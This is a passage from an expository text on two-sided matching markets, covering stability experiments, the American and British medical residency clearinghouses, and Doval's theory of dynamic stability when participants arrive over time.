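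Larger markets did somewhat worse. With 15 people on each side, 8 of 12 markets ended stable, and the final matching took about four and a half minutes.

### Which stable matching people choose

The theory does not predict which of several stable matchings will occur. In the 20 markets where everyone had three possible stable partners, the median stable matching gave everyone the middle one of their three. Of the 15 markets that ended in a stable matching, 12 ended in the median one, and none ended in the one best for the foods or the one best for the colours.

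The pattern of offers explains this result. People made about a third of their offers to their best stable partner, but only 27 per cent of these succeeded, because the proposer was the recipient's worst stable partner. They made fewer offers to their median stable partner, but three quarters of those succeeded. A clearinghouse that runs deferred acceptance may therefore give one side a better deal than it would have got by bargaining freely.

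Twelve markets with the same underlying rankings are not much evidence for a general rule, and in some markets it matters who can make offers. In another treatment, only foods could propose. Where each person had three stable partners, just 5 of 15 markets ended stable, though 4 of those 5 reached the median. In the markets made of two separate groups, where neither group had a median, foods got their best stable matching in 86 per cent of the stable outcomes, up from 27 per cent when both sides could propose.

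Since stability depends only on rankings, the size of the payoffs should not affect it. Echenique and colleagues tested this by keeping the rankings fixed and changing the amounts. They report that the side with more to lose gets its favourite stable partners more often. The median result markets give only weak support for this. When the colours' loss from dropping one place in their ranking rose from 20 to 70 cents, their share of best stable partners fell from 24 to 20 per cent, while the foods' share fell from 11 per cent to zero.

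Larger stakes may also make stability more likely. All ten markets with 70-cent steps on at least one side ended stable, compared with five of the ten with 20-cent steps on both sides. People seem to act on a blocking pair only when the gain is worth the trouble.

Fairness had a smaller effect. In the markets with two groups, people tended towards the extreme matching whose payoffs were less spread out. But in four markets with an unstable matching that paid everyone the same, nobody accepted it.

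### The American residency match

The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from the markets for doctors' first jobs. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) uses the theory to explain the history of the American market, and *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets* (Roth, 1991) compares that history with what happened in Britain.

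By 1944 American hospitals were hiring students two years before they started work. Medical schools stopped this in 1945, but problems then arose in the days after offers went out. Like Gale and Shapley's college applicants, students with one offer and a place on a better hospital's waiting list had to gamble, and put off answering as long as they could. In response, hospitals shortened the time to reply, and by 1949 they considered even 12 hours too long. Some students accepted one job and then left it for a better one.

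A clearinghouse took over in 1952. Students and hospitals still interviewed each other before sending in their rankings. Roth later proved that the procedure always gave a stable matching for those rankings. Although nobody had to take part or accept the result, about 95 per cent of American graduates entered the match and took the jobs it gave them into the 1970s. A student who doubted her result could phone the hospitals she preferred to her match, but in a stable matching each of them would turn her down.

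The clearinghouse turns a drawn-out market into a one-shot market by collecting everyone's rankings at a single deadline, no matter when the interviews took place. A hospital drops one student for another only during the calculation, before anyone has signed a contract or turned down another job.

Married couples were the exception. From the mid-1970s a growing number wanted two jobs in the same area, but the clearinghouse's way of placing couples often produced unstable matches, and many couples left to find jobs on their own. Their leaving supports the stability explanation, because they were the group that the procedure worked badly for. A better procedure could not have solved the problem completely, since a market with couples may have no stable matching.

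### Seven British schemes

The American history alone does not show that stability mattered, because any clearinghouse might have worked. British medicine is a better test. In the 1960s, regions of the National Health Service also had trouble with early hiring, and many copied the American idea without knowing that stability might matter. Roth obtained exact descriptions of seven schemes.

| Scheme | Method | Always stable? | By 1991 |
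| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birmingham, 1966 | Product of the two rankings | No | Abandoned |
| Newcastle, 1967 | Product of the two rankings | No | Abandoned |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Consultants' rankings first, then students' | No | Replaced in 1969 |
| Edinburgh, 1969 | Deferred acceptance | Yes | In use |
| Cardiff, about 1971 | Deferred acceptance | Nearly | In use |
| London Hospital, 1973 | Highest total score | No | In use |
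| Cambridge, 1978 | Highest total score | No | In use |

With only seven schemes, the count is weak evidence. Even if survival had nothing to do with stability, both deferred acceptance schemes would be among the four survivors with probability 2/7. The way the other three failed is more informative.

Newcastle and Birmingham scored each possible match by multiplying the student's ranking of the consultant (the senior doctor offering the post) by the consultant's ranking of the student, and made the matches with the lowest products first. In one of Roth's examples, a consultant and a student rank each other third, which gives a product of nine. Another student ranks that consultant first, and the consultant ranks him sixth, which gives six. The scheme makes the second match first, and the consultant and the first student each end up with their sixth choice.

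The two could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first, since a match is guaranteed when the product of their rankings is one. Every such deal hurts people who rank honestly, because they waste their top choices on partners who are already taken. Newcastle's postgraduate dean told Roth that consultants who kept to the rules were often left with no one to appoint. Shortly before the scheme ended in 1981, up to 80 per cent of cases had only a first choice listed.

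Under deferred acceptance, two people can also guarantee that they are matched by ranking each other first, but they cannot both gain from it, because they would then be a blocking pair. Cardiff's scheme did produce occasional blocking pairs while it limited graduates to one post in a teaching hospital, but nobody could predict them. A scheme seems to last if opportunities to defect are rare and hard to find.

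British graduates also needed two posts, one in medicine and one in surgery. This means that stable matchings and the core are no longer equivalent, so a large group could sometimes gain by exchanging jobs even when no pair could. Participation in Edinburgh and Cardiff stayed high anyway, probably because such exchanges are hard to organise.

The London Hospital and Cambridge are the real exceptions. Their schemes gave points for high rankings and maximised the total, which could separate a student and a consultant who ranked each other first. Private deals were therefore less safe than in Newcastle. Each scheme also served a single medical school, where people knew each other, and an administrator said that refusing a post would be "considered pretty bad form". In one administrator's account, about 70 per cent of the Cambridge or London matches paired mutual first choices, so participants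 may have been coordinating beforehand. If so, some outcomes may have been stable. John Kagel and Roth later compared the two kinds of clearinghouse in a laboratory, in the research on early hiring discussed below.

### When partners also bargain over money

Even with everyone present, the prediction weakens if partners must agree on how to divide their earnings. *Paying to Match* (Agranov, Dianat and colleagues, 2026) studied markets with one low, one middle and one high type on each side. Each pair produces a surplus, and an offer proposes how to split it. Two people now block an outcome if their joint surplus exceeds the total they currently receive.

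| Pair | Surplus in market 1 | Surplus in market 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High and high | 72 | 72 |
| High and middle | 48 | 64 |
| High and low | 24 | 56 |
| Middle and middle | 32 | 48 |
| Middle and low | 16 | 32 |
| Low and low | 8 | 8 |

In market 1 the stable matching pairs participants of the same type, and splitting every surplus in half is stable. When participants knew all the surpluses, 78 per cent of these markets ended stable. In market 2 each high type should match with a low type, for a total surplus of 160 rather than 128. Participants found this matching 73 per cent of the time, but only 14 per cent of the markets ended stable.

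The difficulty was how to split the tokens. If each high type shares 56 equally with a low type, the two high types have 56 between them but could make 72 together. Each could also make 64 with a middle type. The two middle types share 48, so for the outcome to be stable the high types need at least 2 × 64 − 48 = 80 between them, or 40 each on average. They averaged 38.9, so many outcomes were close to stable. If we ignore possible gains of up to 5 tokens (50 cents), the stable share rises from 14 to 58 per cent.

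Hiding the other participants' types reduced the share of stable outcomes to 54 per cent in market 1 and 3 per cent in market 2. Missing information alone doesn't explain the drop, because by the end of 88 per cent of market 1 runs and 95 per cent of market 2 runs, everyone on at least one side had learned what they could earn with each partner. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people stop searching once they have a satisfactory payoff.

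### Costly offers and binding acceptances

Hidden preferences need not do much harm to stability when people don't bargain over money. Comola and Fafchamps (2018), in *An Experimental Study on Decentralized Networked Markets*, found that people were good at reaching stable matches even when they couldn't see others' payoffs. Pais, Pintér and Veszteg (2017), in *Decentralized Matching Markets With(out) Frictions*, studied what happens when offers cost money or acceptances are final. In their experiment, 420 students in Valencia took part in markets with five or ten people on each side. The table gives the percentage of markets that ended in a stable matching.

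| Market | Free offers, free revision | Costly offers, free revision | Free offers, binding acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five a side, preferences known | 69 | 58 | 53 |
| Five a side, preferences hidden | 82 | 31 | 71 |
| Ten a side, preferences known | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Ten a side, preferences hidden | 6 | 0 | 22 |

The reply to an offer reveals something about the recipient's preferences. In the small markets with free offers, hiding preferences raised the average number of offers from 22 to 30 without reducing stability. When each offer carried a charge of 4 points, and a partner ranked one place higher was worth 10 more points, the number fell to 13 and stability fell sharply.

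The larger markets did badly even with free offers and known preferences, far worse than the 15-a-side markets in Los Angeles. Each figure for ten a side comes from only 18 markets, so 6 per cent is one market and 22 per cent is four. Still, the fall from the smaller markets is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that free dealing may not work in markets of every size.

When acceptance is binding, participants can no longer freely revise their matches, but everyone is still present at the start. Binding acceptance lowered stability in three of the four comparisons, but its overall effect was not statistically significant except when combined with a large market. It also raised total earnings. All the small markets with binding acceptance achieved at least 80 per cent of the highest possible total payoff.

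Participants seem to have compensated by accepting more slowly. About half of all offers in these markets got no reply before one of the two people left. Someone with an offer could leave it pending and watch for a better one, much as an employer holds a graduate's application in deferred acceptance. That works as long as the better partner is already in the market and the person who made the first offer is willing to wait.

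## A two-period market with late arrivals

The students in Valencia who left an offer pending were waiting for people already in the market. Someone whose best partner has yet to arrive has a harder choice, because they have to answer today's offer before seeing later ones, which may depend on what everyone else does today. Doval studies this choice in a market with seven people and two periods, small enough to check every possible outcome by hand.

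### Seven people and two dates

Erdős, Kuhn and Gale are on side A, and Rényi and Shapley are on side B. All five are present in the first period, "today". Tucker and Nash join side B in the second period, "tomorrow", and everyone knows they are coming. Two people who match leave the market for good.

Gale and Shapley are two of the people looking for a partner in this example. The names come from a 2021 preprint in which Doval named the participants after mathematicians. The published version has the same market with basketball players on side A and teams on side B.

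Doval gives only the order in which people on side A rank their options, taking delay into account. The numbers below fit that order and use a discount factor of one half for everyone, so any partner is worth half as much tomorrow as today.

| Side A | Options, best first, with their value today |
| --- | --- |
| Erdős | Tucker tomorrow (3), Rényi today (2), Rényi tomorrow (1), Nash tomorrow (0.5) |
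| Kuhn | Tucker tomorrow (5), Shapley today (3), Nash tomorrow (2), Shapley tomorrow (1.5) |
| Gale | Shapley today (4), Shapley tomorrow (2), Tucker tomorrow (1.5) |

| Side B | Arrives | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rényi | Today | Erdős |
| Shapley | Today | Kuhn, Gale |
| Tucker | Tomorrow | Gale, Erdős, Kuhn |
| Nash | Tomorrow | Kuhn, Erdős |

Each agent finds anyone missing from their list unacceptable. Kuhn's list reflects that he likes Nash better than Shapley, but not enough to wait for him. He would take Shapley today over Nash tomorrow, but once tomorrow comes he will prefer Nash to Shapley.

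If Kuhn, Gale, Tucker and Shapley were the only agents and were all present at once, they would form the four-agent market used above to illustrate the classic theorems. In the stable matching that is best for side A, Kuhn gets Tucker and Gale gets Shapley. In the one that is best for side B, Kuhn and Gale swap partners. Adding Erdős complicates the market because Tucker prefers him to Kuhn.

### The pooled market's prediction

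The pooled market treats all seven people as present and able to commit today. When side A proposes, deferred acceptance takes four rounds.

| Round | Proposals | Held after the round | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Erdős to Tucker, Kuhn to Tucker, Gale to Shapley | Tucker holds Erdős, Shapley holds Gale | Kuhn |
| 2 | Kuhn to Shapley | Tucker holds Erdős, Shapley holds Kuhn | Gale |
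| 3 | Gale to Tucker | Tucker holds Gale, Shapley holds Kuhn | Erdős |
| 4 | Erdős to Rényi | Tucker holds Gale, Shapley holds Kuhn, Rényi holds Erdős | Nobody |

When side B proposes, Rényi proposes to Erdős, Tucker to Gale, and both Shapley and Nash to Kuhn. Kuhn keeps Shapley, who is available today. Nash then proposes to Erdős, who prefers Rényi, and the procedure stops with the same pairs as when side A proposes. Since the best stable matching for side A is also the best for side B, the pooled market has only one stable matching. In it, Erdős leaves with Rényi and Kuhn with Shapley today, Gale matches with Tucker tomorrow, and Nash stays single.

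Erdős's proposal to Tucker deprives Kuhn and Gale of their first choices without helping Erdős. It displaces Kuhn, who displaces Gale, who displaces Erdős, and Erdős ends up with Rényi. If he had proposed to Rényi first, Kuhn would have kept Tucker and Gale would have kept Shapley. In the six-agent market above, a₂ could have helped two others in the same way by shortening her list, but she had no reason to. Erdős may have a reason, because he can match with Rényi and leave before Tucker arrives.

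### A matching whose only blocking pair never meets

Suppose Shapley leaves today with Gale rather than Kuhn. Tomorrow Kuhn is the only unmatched person on side A, and he matches with Tucker.

| | Today | Tomorrow | Single |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled matching | Erdős–Rényi, Kuhn–Shapley | Gale–Tucker | Nash |
| Rival matching | Erdős–Rényi, Gale–Shapley | Kuhn–Tucker | Nash |

Kuhn and Gale both get their first choice in the rival matching, and Erdős is no worse off than before. Shapley and Tucker do worse. Shapley would rather have Kuhn, but Kuhn prefers to wait for Tucker. Tucker would rather have Gale, but Gale prefers Shapley today. Only Erdős and Tucker prefer each other to their partners.

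In the pooled market, Erdős and Tucker block the rival matching because they prefer each other to the matches it assigns them. But Erdős leaves before Tucker arrives. Treating them as a blocking pair assumes they can sign a contract today. Without one, Erdős has to turn Rényi down and hope that Tucker will still want him tomorrow.

Doval therefore allows two people to block a matching only if both are available in the same period, whether or not they arrived together. If Erdős waited, he and Tucker could block any matching tomorrow that left them apart even though they preferred each other.

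This rule still excludes many matchings. Suppose that Gale leaves with Shapley today, and that Erdős matches with Tucker and Kuhn with Nash tomorrow. Kuhn would rather have Shapley today than Nash tomorrow, Shapley prefers Kuhn to Gale, and both are present today, so they block this matching. The date of a match can also matter, even when the pairs stay the same. If Kuhn and Shapley, who are paired in the pooled matching, waited until tomorrow to match, Kuhn would leave Shapley for Nash as soon as Nash arrived.

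### What Erdős gets if he waits

Restricting who can block does not settle whether Erdős should accept Rényi. In a one-shot market, he would compare Rényi with being single, which is worth zero whatever the others do. Here he must compare Rényi, worth 2, with waiting. If he waits, three things can happen today.

| Who leaves today | Stable matching tomorrow | Erdős gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Erdős–Tucker, Kuhn–Nash, Gale–Shapley | Tucker (3) |
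| Gale and Shapley | Erdős–Tucker, Kuhn–Nash | Tucker (3) |
| Kuhn and Shapley | Erdős–Rényi, Gale–Tucker | Rényi, a period late (1) |

If Shapley leaves with Kuhn, Gale is still there tomorrow and Tucker chooses him over Erdős. If Shapley leaves with Gale, Erdős faces only Kuhn, whom Tucker likes less than Erdős. So the value of waiting is either 3 or 1, depending on a match between two other people, neither of whom Erdős could match with.

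Economists call such an effect on a third party an externality. Doval and Schenone point out that it arises even though nobody in the model cares whom the others match with. Other people's departures matter because they change who is available tomorrow. The Econometric Society's *Theoretical Economics Best Paper Citation 2024* (2024) describes a "two-way intertemporal feedback", in which people accept or refuse early matches based on what they expect later, and what happens later depends on who accepted early.

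In the rival matching, Erdős leaves today, so its matches for tomorrow apply only if he has gone. To decide whether the matching would hold up, we therefore also need to know what he thinks would happen if he stayed.

### Which conjectures are reasonable

Doval uses the term "conjecture" for a matching that an agent thinks could result from waiting. A conjecture has to include today's matches as well as tomorrow's, since the people who leave today determine who can match tomorrow. In a market that lasts T periods, a conjecture for agent k in period t has to meet three conditions.

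1. Agent k stays unmatched in period t.
2. The people who leave in period t form a stable matching among themselves, in the 1962 sense, where the alternative to a partner is being single forever.
3. From period t + 1 onwards, the matching is dynamically stable for the people who remain and those who arrive later.

All three cases in the table meet these conditions. Under the second condition, Erdős cannot expect Gale to leave with Shapley and Kuhn to leave with Rényi, even though that would let him match with Tucker tomorrow. The condition excludes this expectation because Kuhn and Rényi don't find each other acceptable, and Kuhn and Shapley would both rather leave together.

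The third condition rules out some pessimistic expectations as well as some optimistic ones. Suppose Erdős expects Gale and Shapley to leave today, and expects that tomorrow he will be matched with Rényi and Kuhn with Tucker. Erdős and Tucker would both be present tomorrow and would prefer each other to these partners, so this matching would not last and Erdős has no reason to fear it.

The third condition uses the term "dynamically stable" before we have defined it, but this isn't circular because the condition refers only to the periods after t. No periods follow the last one, so the condition is empty there. We can therefore define dynamic stability for the last period first, then for the last two periods, and so on back to the beginning.

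### The definition of dynamic stability

Let Uₜ(a, μ) be the discounted value of a matching μ to agent a in period t. If a matches with μ(a) in period s, then Uₜ(a, μ) = δˢ⁻ᵗ · u(a, μ(a)). Let Vₜ(b, μ) be the corresponding value for an agent b on side B. The matching μ is dynamically stable if it passes two tests in every period t.

- **Waiting.** Every agent available in period t has at least one conjecture that is no better for them than μ. For an agent a, this means a conjecture ν with Uₜ(a, μ) ≥ Uₜ(a, ν).
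- **Blocking.** There is no pair of agents a and b, both available in period t, with u(a, b) > Uₜ(a, μ) and v(a, b) > Vₜ(b, μ).

With only one period, this definition reduces to the 1962 one. An agent who stays unmatched gets zero whatever the conjecture, so the waiting test requires u(a, μ(a)) ≥ 0, which is individual rationality. Everyone is available at once, so the blocking test excludes exactly the ordinary blocking pairs.

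With more periods, we need to apply the waiting test only to people who match in the period in question. If a matching passes the other tests, anyone it leaves unmatched today can take the matching itself as a conjecture, which gives them no improvement. In the rival matching, for example, Kuhn already waits for Tucker, so announcing that he would wait would change nothing.

The rival matching passes both tests. Erdős can conjecture that if he waits, Kuhn will leave with Shapley and he will get Rényi a period late, which discourages him from waiting. Gale and Rényi already have their first choices. Shapley prefers Kuhn to Gale, but he can't get Kuhn by waiting, because tomorrow Kuhn will prefer both Tucker and Nash to him. If Shapley waits, he will get Gale a period late, whether or not Erdős and Rényi leave today.

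The pooled matching is also dynamically stable, because Kuhn can't count on doing better than Shapley by waiting for Tucker. If Gale and Shapley left today, Tucker would choose Erdős and Kuhn would get Nash, who is worth 2 to him, whereas Shapley today is worth 3.

No other matching is dynamically stable. Only three pairs could match today (Erdős and Rényi, Kuhn and Shapley, and Gale and Shapley), so there are six possibilities for who leaves. Each possibility leads to exactly one stable matching tomorrow.

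| Who leaves today | What follows tomorrow | Who blocks today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Erdős–Tucker, Kuhn–Nash, Gale–Shapley | Kuhn and Shapley |
| Erdős–Rényi | Kuhn–Tucker, Gale–Shapley | Gale and Shapley, who gain by matching sooner |
| Kuhn–Shapley | Erdős–Rényi, Gale–Tucker | Erdős and Rényi, who gain by matching sooner |
| Gale–Shapley | Erdős–Tucker, Kuhn–Nash | Kuhn and Shapley |
| Erdős–Rényi, Kuhn–Shapley | Gale–Tucker | Nobody |
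| Erdős–Rényi, Gale–Shapley | Kuhn–Tucker | Nobody |

In this market, the pooled market's prediction is correct but incomplete. It includes one outcome that can last but omits another that Kuhn and Gale both prefer.

### How much one discouraging conjecture can bear

The argument for the rival matching depends on Erdős expecting the worst outcome from waiting. If he thought his three conjectures equally likely, waiting would be worth 7/3 to him on average, and he would turn Rényi down. Dynamic stability is therefore a weak test. A matching can pass it if suitable beliefs would support the matching, even if those beliefs are unlikely.

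The opposite rule, that a single encouraging conjecture is enough to make people wait, would be too strong. Erdős would then refuse Rényi in both dynamically stable matchings, so no matching would be dynamically stable.

Erdős's fear that Shapley will leave with Kuhn also seems to conflict with the rival matching, which pairs Shapley with Gale. Doval explains that everyone present decides at the same moment whether to match today, so Erdős can't watch the others carry out the plan before he decides. If he rejects his own part in it, others may reject theirs. If he could count on Gale and Shapley to leave together, he would wait for Tucker, and the rival matching would fail. The next section describes how other assumptions about what people expect give different predictions.

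Doval uses a variant of the market to show that analyzing the pooled market can miss outcomes even when nobody is pessimistic. In this variant, only Erdős and Rényi are present today. Kuhn, Gale, Shapley and Tucker arrive tomorrow with the same tastes, Nash never arrives, and nobody minds waiting.

If Erdős waits, nobody else can leave today, because Rényi has no other acceptable partner. All six will then be present tomorrow, and their only stable matching pairs Erdős with Rényi, Kuhn with Shapley and Gale with Tucker. Erdős can therefore form only one conjecture about waiting, which is that he will match with Rényi. He loses nothing by matching with Rényi today, and would gain if he were even slightly impatient.

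Once Erdős has gone, the other four form the four-agent market, which has two stable matchings, and Kuhn may well get Tucker. Erdős and Tucker would block that outcome in the pooled market, so it is unstable under the static definition. But Erdős would gain nothing by waiting for Tucker, because Tucker would then match with Gale.

The variant also shows how much an early departure can affect others. Erdős gets Rényi whether or not he leaves early, but if he leaves, Tucker could end up with his last choice instead of being certain of his first.

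### Why a dynamically stable matching always exists

Doval proves that every market with a finite number of periods has a dynamically stable matching. The value of waiting depends on the matching we are trying to find, so the proof gives each person a fixed outside option, set by the worst conjecture they could hold. This turns today's market into an ordinary static one. Doval adapts the idea from Hiroo Sasaki and Manabu Toda's work on static markets with externalities.

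For a market with two periods, the proof leads to a procedure with three steps.

1. For each person present today, work out what they would get by waiting in every conjecture, and record the worst result.
2. Truncate each person's ranking of today's partners at that value, so that anyone worth less becomes unacceptable. Run deferred acceptance among the people present today with these shorter lists.
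3. Run deferred acceptance tomorrow among those who remain and the new arrivals.

For the first step, Doval goes through every group of other people who might try to match today. Any stable matching within a group will do, because the same people remain unmatched in all of them, by the lone wolf theorem. We then find tomorrow's worst stable matching for the person who waits by running deferred acceptance with the other side proposing.

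Here are the results for the main example.

| Person | Worst case after waiting | Partners still acceptable today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős | Rényi tomorrow (1) | Rényi (2) |
| Kuhn | Nash tomorrow (2) | Shapley (3) |
| Gale | Tucker tomorrow (1.5) | Shapley (4) |
| Rényi | Single, because Erdős gets Tucker | Erdős |
| Shapley | Gale tomorrow | Kuhn, Gale |

In this case, nobody's list gets shorter. Today, Erdős proposes to Rényi, while Kuhn and Gale both propose to Shapley, who keeps Kuhn. Tomorrow, Gale matches with Tucker. The procedure therefore finds the pooled matching but not the rival one.

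The result is always dynamically stable. The people who leave today have no reason to wait, because the truncation removed every partner worth less to them than their worst conjecture. The people who stay have no reason to object, because the whole matching counts as one of their conjectures, since today's leavers form a stable matching among themselves and tomorrow's matching is also stable.

The remaining case is that a and b, both present today, prefer each other to what they get. If each were still on the other's shortened list, they would block today's matching, which deferred acceptance rules out. So one of them, say a, must have cut b, which means that b is worth less to a than a's worst conjecture. If a left today, a's partner is worth at least as much as that conjecture. If a stayed, the matching is itself one of a's conjectures, so it is worth at least as much as the worst one.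 In both cases a does better than with b, which contradicts the assumption that a prefers b.

The argument for people who stay carries over to other definitions. Doval and Schenone show that the same construction works under any rule for conjectures that meets a condition they call consistency. Consistency requires that whenever the construction leaves someone unmatched today, the rule allows the resulting matching as one of that person's conjectures. People who leave today can believe quite different things about what would have happened if they had stayed.

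### Three periods or more

The existence proof extends to longer markets one period at a time. If every two-period market has a dynamically stable matching, then each person in the first period of a three-period market has at least one conjecture. We can find each person's worst conjecture, truncate the rankings and match the first-period people as before. The two remaining periods then have a dynamically stable matching by assumption. The same reasoning extends the result from three periods to four, and so on.

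Turning this proof into a practical procedure is harder. Even with two periods, the first step can take a long time, since 20 other people can form more than a million groups. With three periods, the first step also requires the worst dynamically stable matching of a two-period market, which the two-period procedure does not always find. Doval gives an example with two dynamically stable matchings where the procedure finds only one, although some people do worse in the other.

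Doval left open in 2022 whether an algorithm exists for three or more periods. A computer could in principle check every matching in a finite market, so the interesting question is whether a practical method exists, which still seems to be unanswered. Kadam and Kotowski (2018), in *Multiperiod Matching*, generalise deferred acceptance to several periods and call its outcomes "dynamically stable", but they study a market in which people can revise their matches over time, so their algorithm solves a different problem.

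If nobody minds waiting, everyone can stay unmatched until the last period and then run deferred acceptance. The result is always dynamically stable, but this method misses some other dynamically stable outcomes, including the one in Doval's variant in which Erdős leaves early and Kuhn gets Tucker.

### When Kuhn is more patient

Truncation had no effect in the main example, but it does if Kuhn is more patient. Suppose his discount factor is 0.9 instead of 0.5. Matching with Nash tomorrow is then worth 3.6 to him, more than the 3 he still gets from matching with Shapley today. Since Kuhn's worst case after waiting is still Nash, he cuts Shapley from his list.

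Shapley therefore leaves with Gale today, Erdős leaves with Rényi, and Kuhn gets Tucker tomorrow, so the procedure now produces the rival matching. Erdős still accepts Rényi for fear that Kuhn will leave with Shapley, even though Kuhn has just ruled out doing so.

Doval's definition allows this fear because the people who leave in a conjecture only have to prefer their partners to being single forever, not to waiting. Doval and Schenone later tightened the definition to require that they prefer their partners to waiting. Under the tighter definition, Erdős knows that a patient Kuhn won't leave with Shapley, so he turns Rényi down to wait for Tucker.

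## What an agent who waits can expect

In a one-shot market, the same people are single in every stable matching. But when people arrive over time, who ends up single can depend on what one person believes will happen later.

### Two matchings that leave different people single

Doval demonstrates this with four graduates and three employers, each with one post. Matches are final, and everyone knows who will arrive tomorrow.

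| Agent | Arrives | Acceptable partners, best first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | Today | b₂ tomorrow (4), b₁ today (3), b₃ tomorrow (2.5), b₁ tomorrow (1.5) |
| a₂ | Today | b₁ |
| a₃ | Tomorrow | b₂ |
| a₄ | Tomorrow | b₃, b₂ |
| b₁ | Today | a₁, a₂ |
| b₂ | Tomorrow | a₄, a₁, a₃ |
| b₃ | Tomorrow | a₁, a₄ |

Doval gives only the order of a₁'s options. The numbers fit that order with a discount factor of one half.

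Only b₁ can hire today. If it hires a₁, tomorrow's only stable matching pairs a₃ with b₂ and a₄ with b₃. If it hires a₂ instead, a₁, a₄, b₂ and b₃ will rank each other tomorrow as in the four-agent market that illustrated the classic theorems. a₁ gets b₂ in the graduate-best matching and b₃ in the employer-best one. In both matchings a₃ stays unmatched, because b₂ gets someone it prefers to her.

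Two matchings are dynamically stable.

| | Today | Tomorrow | Single |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early exit | a₁–b₁ | a₃–b₂, a₄–b₃ | a₂ |
| Waiting | a₂–b₁ | a₁–b₂, a₄–b₃ | a₃ |

In the early-exit matching, a₁ takes b₁ because she fears that tomorrow's market would produce the employer-best matching and leave her with b₃. In the waiting matching, she waits and gets b₂. Employer b₁ prefers a₁ to a₂, but a₁ won't accept it, and if b₁ waited too, it would still get a₂, but a period later.

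No other matching passes the test. If b₁ hired a₂ today and a₁ ended up with b₃, then a₁ and b₁ would both prefer to have matched with each other today. If nobody matched today, b₁ would hire a₂ tomorrow, and both would gain by not waiting.

So the lone wolf theorem fails, even though everyone knows exactly who will arrive and when. All three posts fill in both matchings here, but only by coincidence. If a₃ never arrived, the waiting matching would still fill every post, but the early exit would leave b₂ empty, because the only graduate left who would take b₂ prefers b₃. In that case an employment office could fill more posts by persuading one graduate to wait, whereas in a one-shot market it cannot fill more posts by steering people from one stable matching to another.

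The lattice property fails as well. Conway's method for combining two stable matchings lets each graduate choose the better of her two employers, but here a₁ and a₃ both choose b₂. This could not happen in a one-shot market, where a₁ and b₂ would block the early-exit matching because a₁ prefers b₂ to b₁ and b₂ prefers a₁ to a₃. But a₁ has left by the time b₂ arrives, so they cannot block it. Giving each graduate the worse of her two outcomes also fails, because it leaves a₃ and b₂ single even though they would accept each other.

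Graduates a₁ and a₂ do better with the waiting matching, while a₃ does better with the early exit. Among the employers, b₁ does better with the early exit and b₂ with the waiting matching. The conflict over stable outcomes is therefore within each side of the market, rather than between the two sides as in the static theory.

An analysis that uses only one method can miss one of the two matchings. The pooled market's only stable outcome is the waiting matching, while Doval's procedure, which starts from each person's worst case, finds only the early-exit matching.

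### Hopes that cannot all come true

The early exit is still allowed because one discouraging conjecture is enough to stop a₁ from waiting. If one encouraging conjecture were enough to make an agent wait, the market with Erdős and Tucker would have no solution, as we saw. To see why, we can run Doval's procedure on that market using everyone's best conjecture instead of their worst.

Erdős hopes for Tucker, worth 3 to him, so he cuts Rényi, worth 2. Kuhn also hopes for Tucker, worth 5 to him, so he cuts Shapley, worth 3. Shapley then leaves with Gale. Tomorrow Erdős and Kuhn both want Tucker, who chooses Erdős, and Kuhn is left with Nash, worth 2. Kuhn and Shapley would both have done better by leaving together, so they block the procedure's matching.

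A pessimist who turns down a partner because even the worst result of waiting would be better will not regret it, provided that the actual result is one they had considered.

However, the hopes of Erdős and Kuhn are not far-fetched. Erdős would get Tucker if he refused his part in the rival matching while Gale and Shapley still left together. Kuhn would get Tucker if he refused his part in the pooled matching while Erdős still left with Rényi. Each only has to believe that the others will still follow the matching he refuses.

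That belief is one natural reading of rational expectations. If a matching is a good forecast, people should expect others to follow it. But on this reading, Erdős rejects the rival matching and Kuhn rejects the pooled one. Pairs who are present together block every other matching, so the market has no solution.

In an early version of the theory, *A Theory of Stability in Dynamic Matching Markets*, Doval (2016) found that dynamically stable matchings may not exist in two-sided markets such as adoption, or where an authority allocates objects by priority, as in public housing. They always exist in one-sided markets, such as the allocation of organs from deceased donors. Doval called this nonexistence a new form of unravelling, in which people want to match later rather than earlier, and concluded that a clearinghouse for a two-sided market must restrict the option to wait to guarantee efficiency.

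The 2022 theory restores the existence of a stable matching in the same markets by assuming that people hold different beliefs. If real participants expect everyone else to keep to the plan, the earlier conclusion still holds, and some markets have no stable matching.

### If the others can respond

Expecting others to keep to the plan makes sense only if they can't respond. Suppose they learn today that Erdős is staying, and can change their plans before anyone leaves. Kuhn now knows he won't get Tucker, who prefers Erdős to him. If he waits, he will get Nash, worth 2, so he wants Shapley, worth 3, and Shapley prefers him to Gale. Kuhn and Shapley leave together, Gale gets Tucker tomorrow, and Erdős, as he feared, gets Rényi a period late.

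Kuhn's fear comes true in the same way. If the others learn that Kuhn is staying, Gale leaves with Shapley. Erdős then has only Kuhn as a rival for Tucker, so he waits too, and Kuhn gets Nash.

| Who waits | Partner refused today | Result if others keep to the plan | Result if others respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős, in the rival matching | Rényi (2) | Tucker (3) | Rényi tomorrow (1) |
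| Kuhn, in the pooled matching | Shapley (3) | Tucker (5) | Nash (2) |

Whether an agent who waits in this market is right to be hopeful or fearful therefore depends on timing. Doval's assumption that everyone decides at the same moment lies between these two cases. Under it, several conjectures are reasonable, and the theory needs another rule to choose among them.

One argument for the hopeful rule uses what game theorists call forward induction. When people tomorrow see that someone passed up a good partner, they should infer that this person expected something better, and act accordingly. Doval replies that the same inference would also have to guide today's matching, and today's participants cannot respond to a decision they haven't yet seen.

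This reply works for Erdős, whose prospects depend on who leaves today. It works less well for a₁. Whether or not b₁ hires a₂ today, tomorrow has one stable matching that gives a₁ employer b₂ and another that gives her b₃. Only the people present tomorrow need to make the simple inference that a graduate who turned down b₁, worth 3, was not waiting for b₃, worth 2.5. If they act on it, she gets b₂, and the early-exit matching no longer holds. They may not act on it, since b₂ and b₃ both prefer the matching that gives her b₃.

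### Where the pessimistic rule comes from

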